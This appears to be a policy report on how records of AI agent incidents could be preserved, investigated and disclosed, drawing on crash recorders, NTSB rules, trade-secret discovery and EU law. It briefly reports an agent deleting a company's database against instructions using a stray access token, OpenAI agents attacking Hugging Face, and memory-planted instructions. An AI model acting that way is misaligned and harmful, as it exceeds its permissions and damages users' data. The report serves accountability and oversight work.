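Some reports are late or missing because the maker doesn't know about the crash. Consumer Reports cites the NTSB's investigation of two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise system. Ford collected data from its cars to evaluate the system, but had not set up this collection to include crash data. It learned of one crash two weeks later from a social media post, and of the other a month later when the NTSB contacted it. Consumer Reports wants makers to be required to report any crash they have the technical ability to detect. AI developers could also be unaware of incidents involving customers whose data they have agreed by contract not to store.

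### How much of this would work for agents?

NHTSA could write a fixed list of data items because engineers already knew which quantities describe a crash. But an agent's decisive input can be any piece of text. At PocketOS, it may have been an access token in an unrelated file, and nobody writing a list beforehand would have thought to include that file. A standard could still fix the headings, as in the minimal record described earlier, and some headings, such as the time or the model's version, would have short, predictable contents. The headings for inputs and results, however, would have to accept text of any length, which might include a deployer's system prompt or a customer's personal data.

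NHTSA could clear nearly all the fixed fields in its crash reports for publication in advance, but not the narrative. A speed or a date reveals very little, while a company can write anything in the narrative. An agent's transcript is mostly free text of this kind, so someone would have to review each one before publication.

Agents also lack an equivalent of the jolt that triggers a crash recorder to save its data. When the PocketOS agent deleted the database, Railway's system accepted the command like any other. The cause of an incident can date back much further than 20 seconds, for instance if an attacker planted an instruction in the agent's memory weeks earlier. A deployer therefore needs to keep complete logs long enough for someone to notice the harm. UN Regulation 157 takes this approach on a small scale, with six months of entries.

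The reading tool would work well for logs whose format is the secret. A company such as Cursor could keep its internal log format private and give investigators a program that displays the contents. This would not help a developer that wants to keep its model's chain of thought secret, because rivals want the contents themselves.

For those records, the Tempe timeline is a better model than Part 563. An investigator with access to the sensitive material could publish a step-by-step account of what the agent read, how it interpreted it and what it did next. The investigator would choose the relevant steps after the incident, so nobody would have to predict which ones would matter. But the investigator must be independent, because a company that writes its own account can leave out the reason its car stopped.

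## How do air accident investigators handle recorders and proprietary data?

Air accident investigators regularly read manufacturers' confidential engineering data and decide what to publish. In the US, the NTSB does this work, and it also investigated the Tempe crash. Its rules are an obvious model for an independent AI investigator, but they protect recordings of pilots' voices and companies' secrets for different reasons, and Congress did not design them for finding fault.

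### The two recorders

An airliner carries a flight data recorder, which stores readings from the instruments and controls, and a cockpit voice recorder, which stores what the crew say. US airlines may not fly a jet or turboprop airliner without a flight data recorder, although some older types follow a separate recorder rule. The main rule, eCFR's *Digital flight data recorders for transport category airplanes*, lists 91 readings, compared with the 15 that every car recorder must store. The 91 include altitude, airspeed, engine thrust, whether the autopilot is on, the positions of the control surfaces and how hard the pilots are pushing on the controls. Aircraft built after 19 August 2002 must record the first 88, and Boeing 737s built after that date must also record the last three, which concern the rudder system. About a third of the readings are required only if the aircraft already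 has an instrument that supplies them.

The recorder runs from the start of the takeoff roll to the end of the landing roll, and the airline must keep at least the last 25 hours. The airline must also keep the documentation needed to convert the stored values into ordinary units, so investigators do not depend on the manufacturer to decode them.

International investigations follow Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation. The country where the accident happened normally runs the investigation, and it must have the recorders read without delay. It can use another country's laboratory if its own is inadequate. In the US, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) alone decides how and when anyone extracts data from the recorders.

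### What the Lion Air recorders showed

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed into the Java Sea soon after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. Searchers recovered the flight data recorder on 1 November, according to the Aviation Safety Network. They did not find the voice recorder, which held the crew's conversation, until 14 January 2019, 11 weeks after the crash, according to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives. Australia's air accident investigator, the ATSB, helped Indonesia download and analyse the data from both recorders.

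The recorder's readings were enough to identify the main danger. DW's *Crashed Lion Air plane not airworthy* (2018) describes the preliminary report, released 30 days after the crash. The recorder showed the pilots struggling with an automatic system that kept pushing the nose down. An Indonesian investigator said it was still too early to tell whether the system had contributed to the crash.

The system was MCAS, software Boeing had introduced on the MAX. It could tilt the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, an adjustment known as trim. The Aviation Safety Network explains that the software could repeat this adjustment if one sensor gave a falsely high reading of the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

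Investigators could see most of this without any of Boeing's secrets. The US list of flight recorder readings includes the stabiliser's position and the pilots' trim commands. If the stabiliser moves nose-down while the pilots command the opposite, something automatic must be moving it. Similarly, an agent's tool calls can show that it deleted a database against instructions, without showing why.

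Answering other questions required knowledge of the design. Fortune (2018) reported that the control column became harder to pull back during the final dive, but the readings did not show why. The 737 has a component that stiffens the column when the instruments indicate a stall, and the rush of air at high speed has a similar effect. The readings also couldn't show why Boeing had let a single sensor trigger MCAS, or what it had assumed about pilots when it sought approval for the design, so investigators needed design documents, safety analyses and certification records.

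Indonesia's transport safety committee, the KNKT, published its final report, *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), in October 2019. It found that assumptions made during design and certification about how crews would respond to a malfunction had been wrong. According to Molloy's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019), the committee listed nine contributing factors. The evidence for several of them came from neither the recorders nor Boeing. NDTV's *Indonesia's Lion Air Crash Report Recommends Redesign, Better Pilot Training* reports that a repair shop in Florida had miscalibrated the sensor, and that there were strong signs that Lion Air's maintenance staff had not tested it when they fitted it. The first officer had also had trouble handling the aircraft in training. A rival manufacturer would learn almost nothing from maintenance and training records of this kind.

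By the time the report appeared, a second 737 MAX had crashed, in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157 people. A false sensor reading had again set off MCAS. The recorder from the first crash had revealed the danger within weeks, but explaining how the aircraft was certified with it took a year. Similarly, a transcript can quickly show that an AI agent is dangerous, but investigators should expect to need more time to learn from the developer's test results and release decisions whether someone should have caught the danger.

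### Separate rules for secrets and for voices

Under section 1114 of title 49 of the U.S. Code, *Disclosure, availability, and use of information*, anyone may request a copy of a record the NTSB has received, unless an exception applies.

One exception to public disclosure covers trade secrets, and in May 2024 Congress widened it to other confidential business information. The NTSB may pass this material to another federal agency, to a congressional committee with jurisdiction, or to a court whose order keeps it confidential. The NTSB may also publish the material to protect health and safety, but it must first notify the company and let it comment, in writing or in a closed session, unless the delay would be harmful.

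The Code of Federal Regulations (2021) requires a company to mark each page that it believes contains a secret. The NTSB can still publish the information if this is necessary to support a key finding, a safety recommendation or its statement of the probable cause, but it must give the company at least ten days' notice. The company can therefore object to publication but cannot block it. By contrast, OpenAI could remove almost any non-public information from METR's report.

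A separate exception prohibits the NTSB from releasing audio from cockpit recordings. It publishes only the parts of the transcript it considers relevant, either at a public hearing or when it releases most of the other factual reports.

This exception has little to do with trade secrets. Annex 13 groups cockpit recordings with witness statements and medical details, and warns that people may stop speaking openly to investigators if such records are used for other purposes. An authority may therefore release the records only if it decides that the benefit outweighs the likely harm to current and future investigations, according to the test quoted by the pilots' federation IFALPA. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, does not use voice recordings to fine pilots or act against their licences, according to a rule reprinted by Angle of Attack. Annex 13's list of protected records includes neither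 manufacturers' trade secrets nor raw flight data recorder readings.

The reasons for keeping cockpit recordings secret apply only partly to an agent's chain of thought. Privacy is a reason to protect users whose words appear in a transcript, but it is not an obvious reason to hide the model's own reasoning from a victim. The concern that disclosure discourages candour applies more closely. If the public could read every chain of thought, developers might train their models to write presentable ones, which would weaken the reasoning as evidence. So even where the trade secret claim is weak, there is a case for following the cockpit rule by letting investigators read everything and giving the public only the relevant passages.

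### Safety findings in a lawsuit

Under Annex 13, the sole objective of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. The NTSB's rules similarly describe its investigations as fact-finding with "no adverse parties". The NTSB does name a probable cause, but as a finding about safety, and it doesn't decide whether anyone breached a legal duty.

US law enforces this separation in court. Under section 1154 of title 49 of the U.S. Code, nobody may use any part of the NTSB's accident report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. A claimant suing over the Tempe crash, for example, could not have shown a jury the NTSB's conclusions about Uber's weak supervision. But the bar does not cover factual accident reports, which contain the results of the investigator's work without the Board's determinations. Claimants can use those facts but must prove fault with their own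 experts and evidence.

Section 1154 also restricts the use of cockpit recordings. A judge reviews the material in private and may give a party more than the published transcript only if the party needs it for a fair trial. The judge must then limit its use to that case and keep it from anyone who doesn't need it. If the recording becomes evidence, the judge seals it.

| Material | Main reason for restricting it | What the public gets | Use in a lawsuit for damages |
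|---|---|---|---|
| Flight data and other facts | None, apart from any trade secrets they contain | The factual reports | No special bar |
| Cockpit voice recording | Crew privacy and candour | Relevant parts of the transcript, never the sound | Only if a fair trial requires it, and under seal |
| Manufacturer's trade secrets | Commercial value | Only what health and safety require | Under a court order that keeps them confidential |
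| NTSB's report with the probable cause | Separation of safety from blame | The whole report, except for protected material | Barred |

This separation lets a manufacturer help investigators find a design flaw without giving claimants an official finding to use against it. But victims have to argue the question of cause again. If an agency investigating AI incidents copied these rules exactly and examined the PocketOS deletion, PocketOS could use the agency's timeline in court but not its view of what had gone wrong.

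### Manufacturers inside the investigation

The NTSB gets much of its technical help from the companies involved. Under its party system, the investigator in charge can invite organisations to join the investigation if their staff, activities or products played a part in the accident and they can supply qualified technical people. Only the FAA has a right to take part. When an American-made aircraft crashes abroad, the NTSB represents the US in the other country's investigation and can bring in advisers to work under its supervision, including some from the manufacturer.

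Including these companies is open to criticism because they may be responsible for the accident. A manufacturer's engineers can suggest which tests to run and which documents matter, and the company can submit its own proposed findings and probable cause. Victims have no equivalent role, because the rules exclude anyone who represents claimants or insurers. The rules also exclude anyone who holds a legal position, but an engineer can still take what they have learned back to an employer that expects to be sued.

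No agency could employ experts on every aircraft, so investigators would depend on the manufacturer even if it were not a party to the investigation. As a party, the manufacturer has to answer questions under the NTSB's direction, often alongside an airline with an interest in contradicting it. It must not release information before the NTSB does. If it reviews its own procedures because of the accident, it must give the NTSB the findings. The NTSB can expel a party that withholds information, and it alone determines the probable cause.

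The NTSB's party form deals with lawsuits more directly, requiring each representative to certify that they are not taking part to prepare for litigation. They also agree that, once the NTSB lifts its restrictions, their organisation will not claim legal privilege over anything it received through the investigation.

These safeguards seem to address the worry that a manufacturer could steer the result, provided the NTSB has enough expertise of its own to notice. They do less to address unequal access, since claimants still see the evidence much later. Both problems could be worse for AI. METR did most of its reading at OpenAI with the help of an OpenAI model, and nobody with an opposing interest was present. Hugging Face would have been a natural second party because it had its own logs and good reason to question OpenAI's account.

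The NTSB may show one party's proprietary information to the other parties, although it must protect that information's confidentiality as far as possible. This part of the party system would need to change for AI incidents, because a company that deploys another developer's model may well be training its own, whereas an airline that sees Boeing's engineering data is unlikely to start building airliners. A body investigating AI incidents could let the other parties read excerpts and keep bulk transcripts with raw reasoning for its own staff.

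### Which powers would an AI investigator need?

In *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (September 2026), the research organisation GovAI recommends requiring independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, including those that happen during training, testing or internal use. It also recommends rules on which data developers must preserve. It describes the investigations that followed some recent incidents, including the one at Hugging Face, as limited and voluntary, and says they left important questions unanswered.

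METR's researchers were independent, but they had no legal right to the evidence needed to answer those questions. NTSB investigators can inspect and copy any relevant record, whatever its date, and take possession of it if necessary. If a company refuses, the NTSB can issue a subpoena that a federal court will enforce. Court enforcement matters because the civil penalty in the 2021 rules was at most $1,742. With similar powers, METR could have demanded the alerts and incident tickets showing what OpenAI's staff knew before the attack.

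A right to records is useless if nobody has kept them. After an accident, an aircraft's operator must keep all records, internal documents and memoranda dealing with it until the NTSB says otherwise. An AI rule would have to require record-keeping before anyone knows of an incident, because the harm an agent does can go unnoticed for weeks.

Confidential handling makes compelled access reasonable for developers. The NTSB can read a trade secret without publishing it, so a company cannot refuse just because the information is valuable. The remaining risk is theft. Thormodsson's *Update from ICAO Accident Investigation Section* lists protecting sensitive accident records from cyber attacks among the current concerns of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency behind Annex 13. An agency holding thousands of raw transcripts from several AI developers would be a very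 attractive target. It might do better to read the largest collections on the developers' premises, as METR did, while keeping the right to return.

For everyone outside the investigation, the power to decide what to publish matters most. Under Annex 13, the countries where an aircraft was designed and built receive the draft report and normally have 30 days to comment, or 60 if they ask for more time. The investigating country can accept a comment or, if the commenting country wishes, print it as an appendix so that readers can see the disagreement. OpenAI also gave METR comments, but METR's readers cannot see what changed as a result.

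These powers also depend on the government that backs them. Thormodsson reports that some recent accidents, linked to suspected deliberate interference, raised doubts about whether investigators could work independently. An amendment to Annex 13 that applies from November 2028 addresses this through measures such as handing the investigation to another country or inviting outside observers. A government that relies on a developer's models for its own work could have a similar conflict of interest when one of those models causes harm.

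GovAI also suggests trying "safe harbor" arrangements to encourage companies to report early and candidly. These could make it harder to determine who was at fault if they stopped victims from using what a company had reported. The American rules for air accidents offer a compromise by allowing the agency's factual reports, but not its conclusions, to be used in court.

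## Can a court examine the records without making them public?

Victims of an air accident in the US can use the NTSB's factual reports in court, but no agency produces such reports about AI agents. If PocketOS sued, it would have to get its evidence through discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit in which each side can demand relevant material from the other. Trade secrets have no absolute privilege against discovery, as the Supreme Court wrote in *Federal Open Market Committee v. Merrill* (1979). But Rule 26(c)(1)(G) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a judge issue a protective order that forbids the disclosure of a trade secret or allows it only in a specified way.

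Federal courts commonly use a three-step test to decide whether a company must hand over information it calls a trade secret. First, the company must show that the information legally qualifies as a trade secret and that disclosure could harm the company. The party seeking the information must then show that it is relevant and necessary to the case. Finally, the judge weighs that need against the possible harm. Some states do have a trade secret privilege, but with exceptions. New Jersey's does not apply where it would tend to conceal fraud or cause injustice.

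Robinson (2026), who runs a publication on electronic evidence, points out that a court would ask the usual questions about agent logs: whether they are relevant, whether the request is proportionate, and whether the party possesses or controls them. Once a company can reasonably expect a lawsuit, it must take reasonable steps to keep relevant logs. If it doesn't, and logs are lost that can't be replaced, a judge can order a remedy for the harm to the other side, but the harshest sanctions require proof that the company meant to deprive its opponent of the evidence.

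Control matters for PocketOS because, if it sued only Cursor, Anthropic would be an outsider to the case and PocketOS would need a subpoena to get the readable chain of thought. A judge can cancel a subpoena that demands an outsider's trade secret unless the claimant shows a substantial need that it can't otherwise meet without undue hardship. PocketOS would also have to act quickly, because Anthropic deletes inputs and outputs after 30 days by default.

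### The usual tools

The most common restriction is "attorneys' eyes only", which lets the opponent's outside lawyers and approved experts read the material but not the opponent's own staff. Crane's lawyers could then read Cursor's system prompt but could not show it to Crane. This restriction suits prompts, configuration records and single transcripts, because a lawyer can understand most of them without running anything.

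Courts often order that source code be inspected on a computer with no internet connection, usually at the offices of the owner or its lawyers. An expert reads the code there and may take away only limited extracts. The same arrangement would suit a scaffold's code or a large set of transcripts that include raw reasoning.

A judge can also appoint a neutral expert, who examines the material and reports to the court and both parties. This helps when the parties can't agree on whom to trust, though both then depend on the expert to ask the right questions. If confidential material is used in a motion or a trial, the court can seal it and publish a redacted version. Sealing is harder to justify than secrecy during discovery, because the American public has a presumptive right to see what a judge relied on.

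### Two criminal cases about secret software

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Eric Loomis's sentence even though nobody outside the company Northpointe could see how its software had scored him. The report to the sentencing judge included scores from that software, COMPAS, which estimates the risk of reoffending. Northpointe treated how it weighted the factors as a trade secret. Loomis had asked for a new sentencing hearing, arguing that a defendant can't challenge a score without knowing how the software produced it.

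The court refused, reasoning that Loomis could check the answers entered into the program and see the resulting scores, and that the scores had not determined his sentence. But it required future reports to warn judges that the program's maker had kept its method secret.

The reasoning in *Loomis* would help someone in PocketOS's position, even though the case looks like a precedent for secrecy. Loomis lost partly because he could check the inputs. PocketOS may not have everything that Cursor's scaffold fed to the model, so by the same logic it has a good claim to at least the full inputs.

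Five years later, an appeals court in New Jersey ordered Cybergenetics to open the source code of its DNA analysis program, TrueAllele. Prosecutors had charged Corey Pickett with murder after a shooting in Jersey City. Samples from a revolver were unsuitable for traditional DNA analysis, so the state sent the data to Cybergenetics, and TrueAllele identified Pickett as a source of the DNA. The defence asked for the source code and development records to challenge the program's reliability before trial. The trial judge refused, as courts in other states had, according to Forensic Magazine's *Corey Pickett Case Puts New Jersey Courts and TrueAllele Head-to-Head*.

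By then the two sides were mainly arguing about the terms of inspection (*State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett*, Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, 2021).

| Term | Cybergenetics' first offer | Defence's proposed order |
|---|---|---|
| Computer | Stand-alone, accepting no storage devices | Stand-alone, with any software the expert needs |
| Notes | By hand only, and surrendered afterwards | Inspection notes, screenshots and extracts of code for the expert's report |
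| Penalty for a breach | Automatic fine of $1 million, with the expert liable for all consequences | Civil and criminal sanctions |
| Experts with an interest in competing software | Excluded | Excluded |

Cybergenetics later agreed to let the expert keep the notes, but still insisted on pen and paper. Its founder, Mark Perlin, had testified that the program had about 170,000 lines of code and would take eight and a half years to read at ten lines an hour. He meant to show that reading the code was pointless, but the program's length is also a reason an expert would need to search the code and run it. The defence's expert said that being unable to compile or run the code would undermine a rigorous inspection.

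The appeals court held that a defendant who shows a particular need is entitled to the source code, along with records of testing, bugs and changes, under a suitable protective order. It said judges should consider whether the request has a rational basis, how specific it is, how the court can protect the company's intellectual property, and any other relevant facts.

PocketOS could easily meet most of this test, since a request for the record of one run is very specific. But the defendant in *Pickett* faced a murder charge, and the court gave heavy weight to the fact that his liberty was at stake. A company that has lost a database has a weaker claim to a developer's secrets, so a court might well give it the transcript but not the scaffold's code.

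### Should a trade secret ever defeat a request?

The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler argued in *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018) that courts should not recognise a trade secret privilege in criminal cases. Trade secret law exists to stop competitors from taking a business advantage, and a defendant is rarely a competitor. Rival companies already get each other's secrets in civil suits under protective orders, so Wexler sees no reason to give people facing prison less access. A privilege would also encourage companies to claim too much, because nobody could check the claim without seeing the material.

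Sonia Katyal, another legal scholar, argued more broadly in *The Paradox of Source Code Secrecy* (2019) that governments increasingly hand decisions about people to private software, and that companies then use intellectual property law to keep the public from examining those decisions. In her view, secrecy originally meant to protect software from competitors ends up shielding it from criticism.

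The best argument for secrecy is that a protective order works only if people obey it. A court can punish someone who breaks the order, but it can't make a competitor forget what it learned. The owner may never find out about the leak. If a company trains its model on leaked transcripts, the model gets somewhat better, but there is no copied file for an investigator to find. Each new lawsuit also lets more people see the secret, and a claimant may demand the most sensitive material mainly to force a settlement.

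Defenders also argue that a court learns more from testing a program than from reading its code. New Jersey's attorney general relied on validation studies of TrueAllele in *Pickett*, and Cybergenetics said it had supplied more than thirty studies and publications. This argument is even stronger for an AI model, because nobody can tell from reading its weights whether it will ignore a rule.

But tests can miss a difference between the program that the company tested and the one it used. According to Upturn, a group that filed a brief in *Pickett*, the version of TrueAllele used in the case was newer than every validation study the state cited. When experts examined a similar DNA program in New York, they found that its code did not implement the methods its own validation studies had described. (The court also cited errors in STRmix, a competitor of TrueAllele, but STRmix (2021) disputes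 some of what the supporting briefs said about it.)

Wexler seems to have the better argument about incident records, but the defenders seem to have the better one about weights. A transcript shows what happened on one occasion, and no later test can replace it. A single transcript is also worth little to a rival. Weights are worth a great deal to a rival, and a judge would learn almost nothing from them. A court that treats "the model" as one secret would make the mistake of either withholding the transcripts or disclosing the weights.

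### Twenty million ChatGPT conversations

The largest test so far of how courts handle AI logs is the copyright case that The New York Times brought against OpenAI in December 2023. Other news organisations joined later. They wanted logs of ChatGPT conversations to show how often it reproduced their articles.

The plaintiffs first asked for 120 million conversations, then accepted OpenAI's proposal of 20 million. OpenAI later tried to hand over only the conversations that matched search terms related to the plaintiffs' works, according to Pearl Cohen's *OpenAI Must Produce Millions of User Conversation Logs in Discovery*. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang rejected this because conversations that reproduced no articles could also bear on OpenAI's fair use defence. Her *Order* of 7 November 2025 concerned all 20 million conversations, with identifying details removed.

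OpenAI (2025) appealed to the district judge, Sidney Stein, mainly on grounds of privacy and proportionality. It was more worried about strangers reading users' conversations than about rivals learning how ChatGPT worked. Wang had relied on three safeguards, listed in Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026): cutting the number of conversations from tens of billions to 20 million, removing identifying details, and a protective order already in place. Stein upheld the orders on 5 January 2026. He distinguished the conversations from secretly wiretapped phone calls because users had voluntarily given their words to OpenAI.

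By then OpenAI had produced the sample with over 19 billion redactions made by an AI tool, an average of at least 950 for each of the 20 million conversations. Wang called the data "unusable". OpenAI supplied a less redacted version on 22 January. In March, Wang ordered it to produce two more collections, of 78 million and 10 million logs, and to agree a way of protecting users' privacy, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) explains that these logs predate a filter that stops ChatGPT from reproducing protected text.

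The plaintiffs also doubt that the sample was representative. In a July request for sanctions, the News Plaintiffs (2026) said that OpenAI had replaced more than a million of the sampled conversations because it had kept deleting logs after a court ordered it to preserve them, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. They also said that OpenAI had told the court it couldn't search its logs for their articles when it had already done so. OpenAI replied that the plaintiffs were trying to "rewrite history" and avoid proving their case, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026).

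Both sides have still found the logs useful. In September, OpenAI told the court that it had found only 24 verbatim reproductions in the 20 million conversations, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*. As of 2 November, the judge had not yet decided whether the copying was fair use (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

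These rulings are encouraging for someone harmed by an agent. If a court can order 20 million strangers' conversations into evidence, there is only a weak privacy objection to disclosing one run that the claimant's own employee started, although other people's names may need to be removed from the transcript. However, the logs consisted of users' prompts and ChatGPT's answers, so the rulings don't settle how a court would treat a chain of thought that the developer has never shown to customers.

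### Logs as proof of harm

Claimants have also begun to use chatbot logs to prove that a product injured someone. Benesch's *AI Reporter* (2026) describes a California lawsuit alleging that design flaws in OpenAI's GPT-4o intensified a man's delusions and led to a murder-suicide. The estate of his mother, whom he killed, had already sued OpenAI and Microsoft, and it says OpenAI refused to give it the complete conversations. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025, already had their son's conversations when they sued OpenAI, because they had found them on his phone.

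A claimant gets discovery only after filing a complaint detailed enough to survive an early motion to dismiss, so whether a family can describe the harm in its complaint may depend on whose device held the logs. Here too, the natural objection to disclosure is privacy, including the privacy of the dead. These cases won't test a claim that hidden reasoning is a trade secret, because GPT-4o doesn't write a separate chain of thought.

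Courts are likely to face that question sooner with agents. In *When AI Agents Go Rogue, the Logs Become Evidence*, Ralph Losey separates the reasoning that OpenAI's agents wrote for themselves from the messages they left for one another, and treats both as evidence of how the attack on Hugging Face developed. A court could order the messages produced without deciding anything about the reasoning, and might prefer to start with the messages.

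### Europe puts a price on withholding

Most European countries have nothing like American discovery. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, partly fills this gap for people harmed by defective products. It counts software as a product, and the claimant doesn't have to prove that the maker was negligent.

Under Article 9, a claimant must first present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The court must then require the defendant to disclose its relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. If the evidence includes a trade secret, the court can take specific measures to keep it confidential during and after the case. It can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an easily understood form, which would help a claimant faced with millions of tokens of log files.

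Under Article 10, if the defendant refuses to disclose evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. The claimant still has to prove the damage and that the defect caused it, but the court presumes the causal link if the damage is typical of that kind of defect. Even when the defendant has disclosed its evidence, the court can presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The defendant may rebut any of these presumptions.

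The presumption compensates victims well, but it is a poor way to find out what caused an incident. Suppose an agent deletes a person's family photographs and the developer won't disclose the transcript. The developer probably pays for the photographs but keeps its secret, which could be worth the money when the claim is small. Nobody outside the company would learn why the agent deleted the photographs.

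The directive would not help PocketOS because it compensates only natural persons and excludes data used for professional purposes. The European Commission proposed a separate directive with disclosure rules for negligence claims over AI but withdrew it in 2025, so businesses must rely on national law and their contracts.

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the Product Liability Directive into national law, and it covers only products placed on the market after that date. If a country misses the deadline, claimants there can't rely on the directive itself against a private company, but judges must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can. Developers update hosted models so often that lawyers will probably argue about when a given model was placed on the market.

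The Court of Justice of the European Union has addressed who decides whether a trade secret outweighs a right to an explanation. In case C-203/22, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The customer asked how the check had worked, and Dun & Bradstreet cited trade secrecy.

The court ruled in February 2025 that the company must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. National law cannot exclude trade secrets from access as a general rule. The court added that telling people how different data about them would have changed the result might be an adequate explanation, but handing over a complicated formula would not.

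This right covers only automated decisions that use personal data and significantly affect someone. A driver whose rental application an agent rejected might have it, but PocketOS would not. Still, the procedure is sensible for any dispute about an agent's records, because someone other than the developer reads the material and decides whether it is secret.

### Where protective orders fail

Protected material can leak. During Apple's patent litigation with Samsung, Samsung's outside law firm sent Samsung an expert report without properly redacting the confidential terms of Apple's licence with Nokia, and dozens of Samsung employees gained access to them. The judge found no deliberate plan, but ordered the firm to pay about $2 million in costs. A similar mistake would harm an agent's developer most if it exposed a large collection of raw transcripts, so those should stay on an isolated computer.

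Isolating the records can also create problems. OpenAI let the news organisations search its training data only in a "sandbox", a room in San Francisco with laptops that OpenAI provided. The plaintiffs counted nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week, and in November 2024 they reported that OpenAI's engineers had erased their programs and search results from one of the machines. OpenAI blamed a change the plaintiffs had requested. Whichever side is right, a party that controls the room can damage its opponent's work even by accident, a risk that a neutral host would remove.

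All of this is expensive. By July 2026 the plaintiffs had counted at least fourteen motions, eleven hearings and six settlement conferences over the evidence they sought, and OpenAI says it has spent millions of dollars on discovery. Large newspapers can pay for this, but PocketOS probably could not, and the cost of arguing about an order could exceed the value of its claim. A standard order for agent incidents, setting out in advance which categories of record it covers and who may read them, would help small claimants more than any new legal right.

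Suitable experts are also scarce. Both sides in *Pickett* reasonably wanted to exclude anyone with an interest in competing software, but many of the people who best understand AI agents work for AI companies or hope to. Sometimes the opposing party is itself a competitor. The US District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Order* (2026) concerns a request by Elon Musk's companies X and xAI to compel discovery in their suit against Apple and OpenAI. OpenAI objected to the request. In such a case, a judge has good reason to keep raw reasoning away from the claimant's engineers altogether.

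An expert will probably need an AI model to read long transcripts, as METR did. If that model belongs to a competitor, the expert will be sending one developer's secrets to another's servers. If it belongs to the defendant, the defendant may be able to see what its opponent is looking for. The order should therefore specify the model and where it runs. An open-weight model on the isolated computer avoids both problems, although it may be worse at reading the transcripts.

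The public may learn very little from a court's examination of the records. In the Times case, redactions in the September filings cover much of what each side considers its strongest material. A trial can make evidence public, as *Benavides v. Tesla* did, but most American civil cases settle before trial, often on confidential terms. PocketOS could learn exactly why an agent deleted its database but be forbidden to tell the agent's other users.

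Protective orders usually limit the use of disclosed records to one case, so the next victim would have to seek them again. Judges can avoid this by letting claimants share the records with people bringing similar claims, or with a regulator that has its own duty of confidentiality. American courts have allowed such sharing in product liability cases, though companies resist it.

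## What must AI developers record and report, and what may they redact?

A court can only order a company to hand over records that still exist, and a victim who doesn't know that an AI agent was involved won't ask for any. Lawmakers can address both problems by requiring companies to keep logs and report incidents. As of 6 December 2026, the European Union and California have some binding rules of this kind, and New York's take effect on 1 January 2027. The US government has demanded incident reports from every AI company but hasn't specified a penalty for not sending them.

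### European logs from December 2027

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, applies its logging duties only to "high-risk" systems. Most are for particular uses, such as hiring, credit scoring, border control and running critical infrastructure. The rest are parts of products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices.

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log must help people identify risks and monitor how the system is working. The article specifies what to log only for systems that recognise people at a distance, for example by their faces. Those systems must log when each use started and ended, which database they searched, any input that led to a match, and who checked the result. For other systems, a provider could argue that event names and times are enough. However, AI investigators in Zhu and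 Pu's experiments almost never found the origin of a failure from those alone.

Article 19 requires the provider, the company that supplies the system, to keep these logs for at least six months. Article 26 requires the same of the deployer. Each has to keep only the logs under its control. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change the period.

Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the national authority where the incident happened. A serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The deadline is usually 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, but ten days for a death and two for disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must then investigate, and it must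 tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This rule would be valuable for AI agents, because a developer that quickly retrains a faulty model may remove the behaviour that an investigator needs to reproduce.

Amendments in 2026 postponed the high-risk rules before most of them took effect. The date for the listed uses moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the date for regulated products moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, so in practice it is delayed too. Even after 2027, these rules would probably not help a company like PocketOS, because writing software and managing servers are not among the listed uses.

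### What the most capable models' developers must report

The AI Act's separate rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable models to document serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

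The details are in a code of practice from July 2025. Signing it is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused. Signatories have five days to make an initial report of a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model's weights. The deadlines for other harms match those in Article 73. Signatories must submit a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

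These reports must include the chain of events, the outputs that led to the harm, the inputs and safeguard failures that contributed, and an analysis of the root cause. Signatories must keep the relevant documentation for at least five years, but the code does not clearly require them to keep every transcript, so a developer could file an accurate analysis and later delete most of the material it was based on.

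OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face incident, according to GovAI, though the law may not have required it to. The AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and this exclusion may cover the internal model behind most of the attack. OpenAI would have had more trouble relying on it for the agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale.

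Article 78 requires officials to protect trade secrets, including source code, in the information they receive, and to request only data that is strictly necessary for their work. This makes it hard for a developer to justify withholding an incident record from the AI Office on the grounds that it contains a trade secret. But officials must also delete the data once they no longer need it, so a victim who sues two years later can't count on the regulator to have a copy.

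### A short report to California

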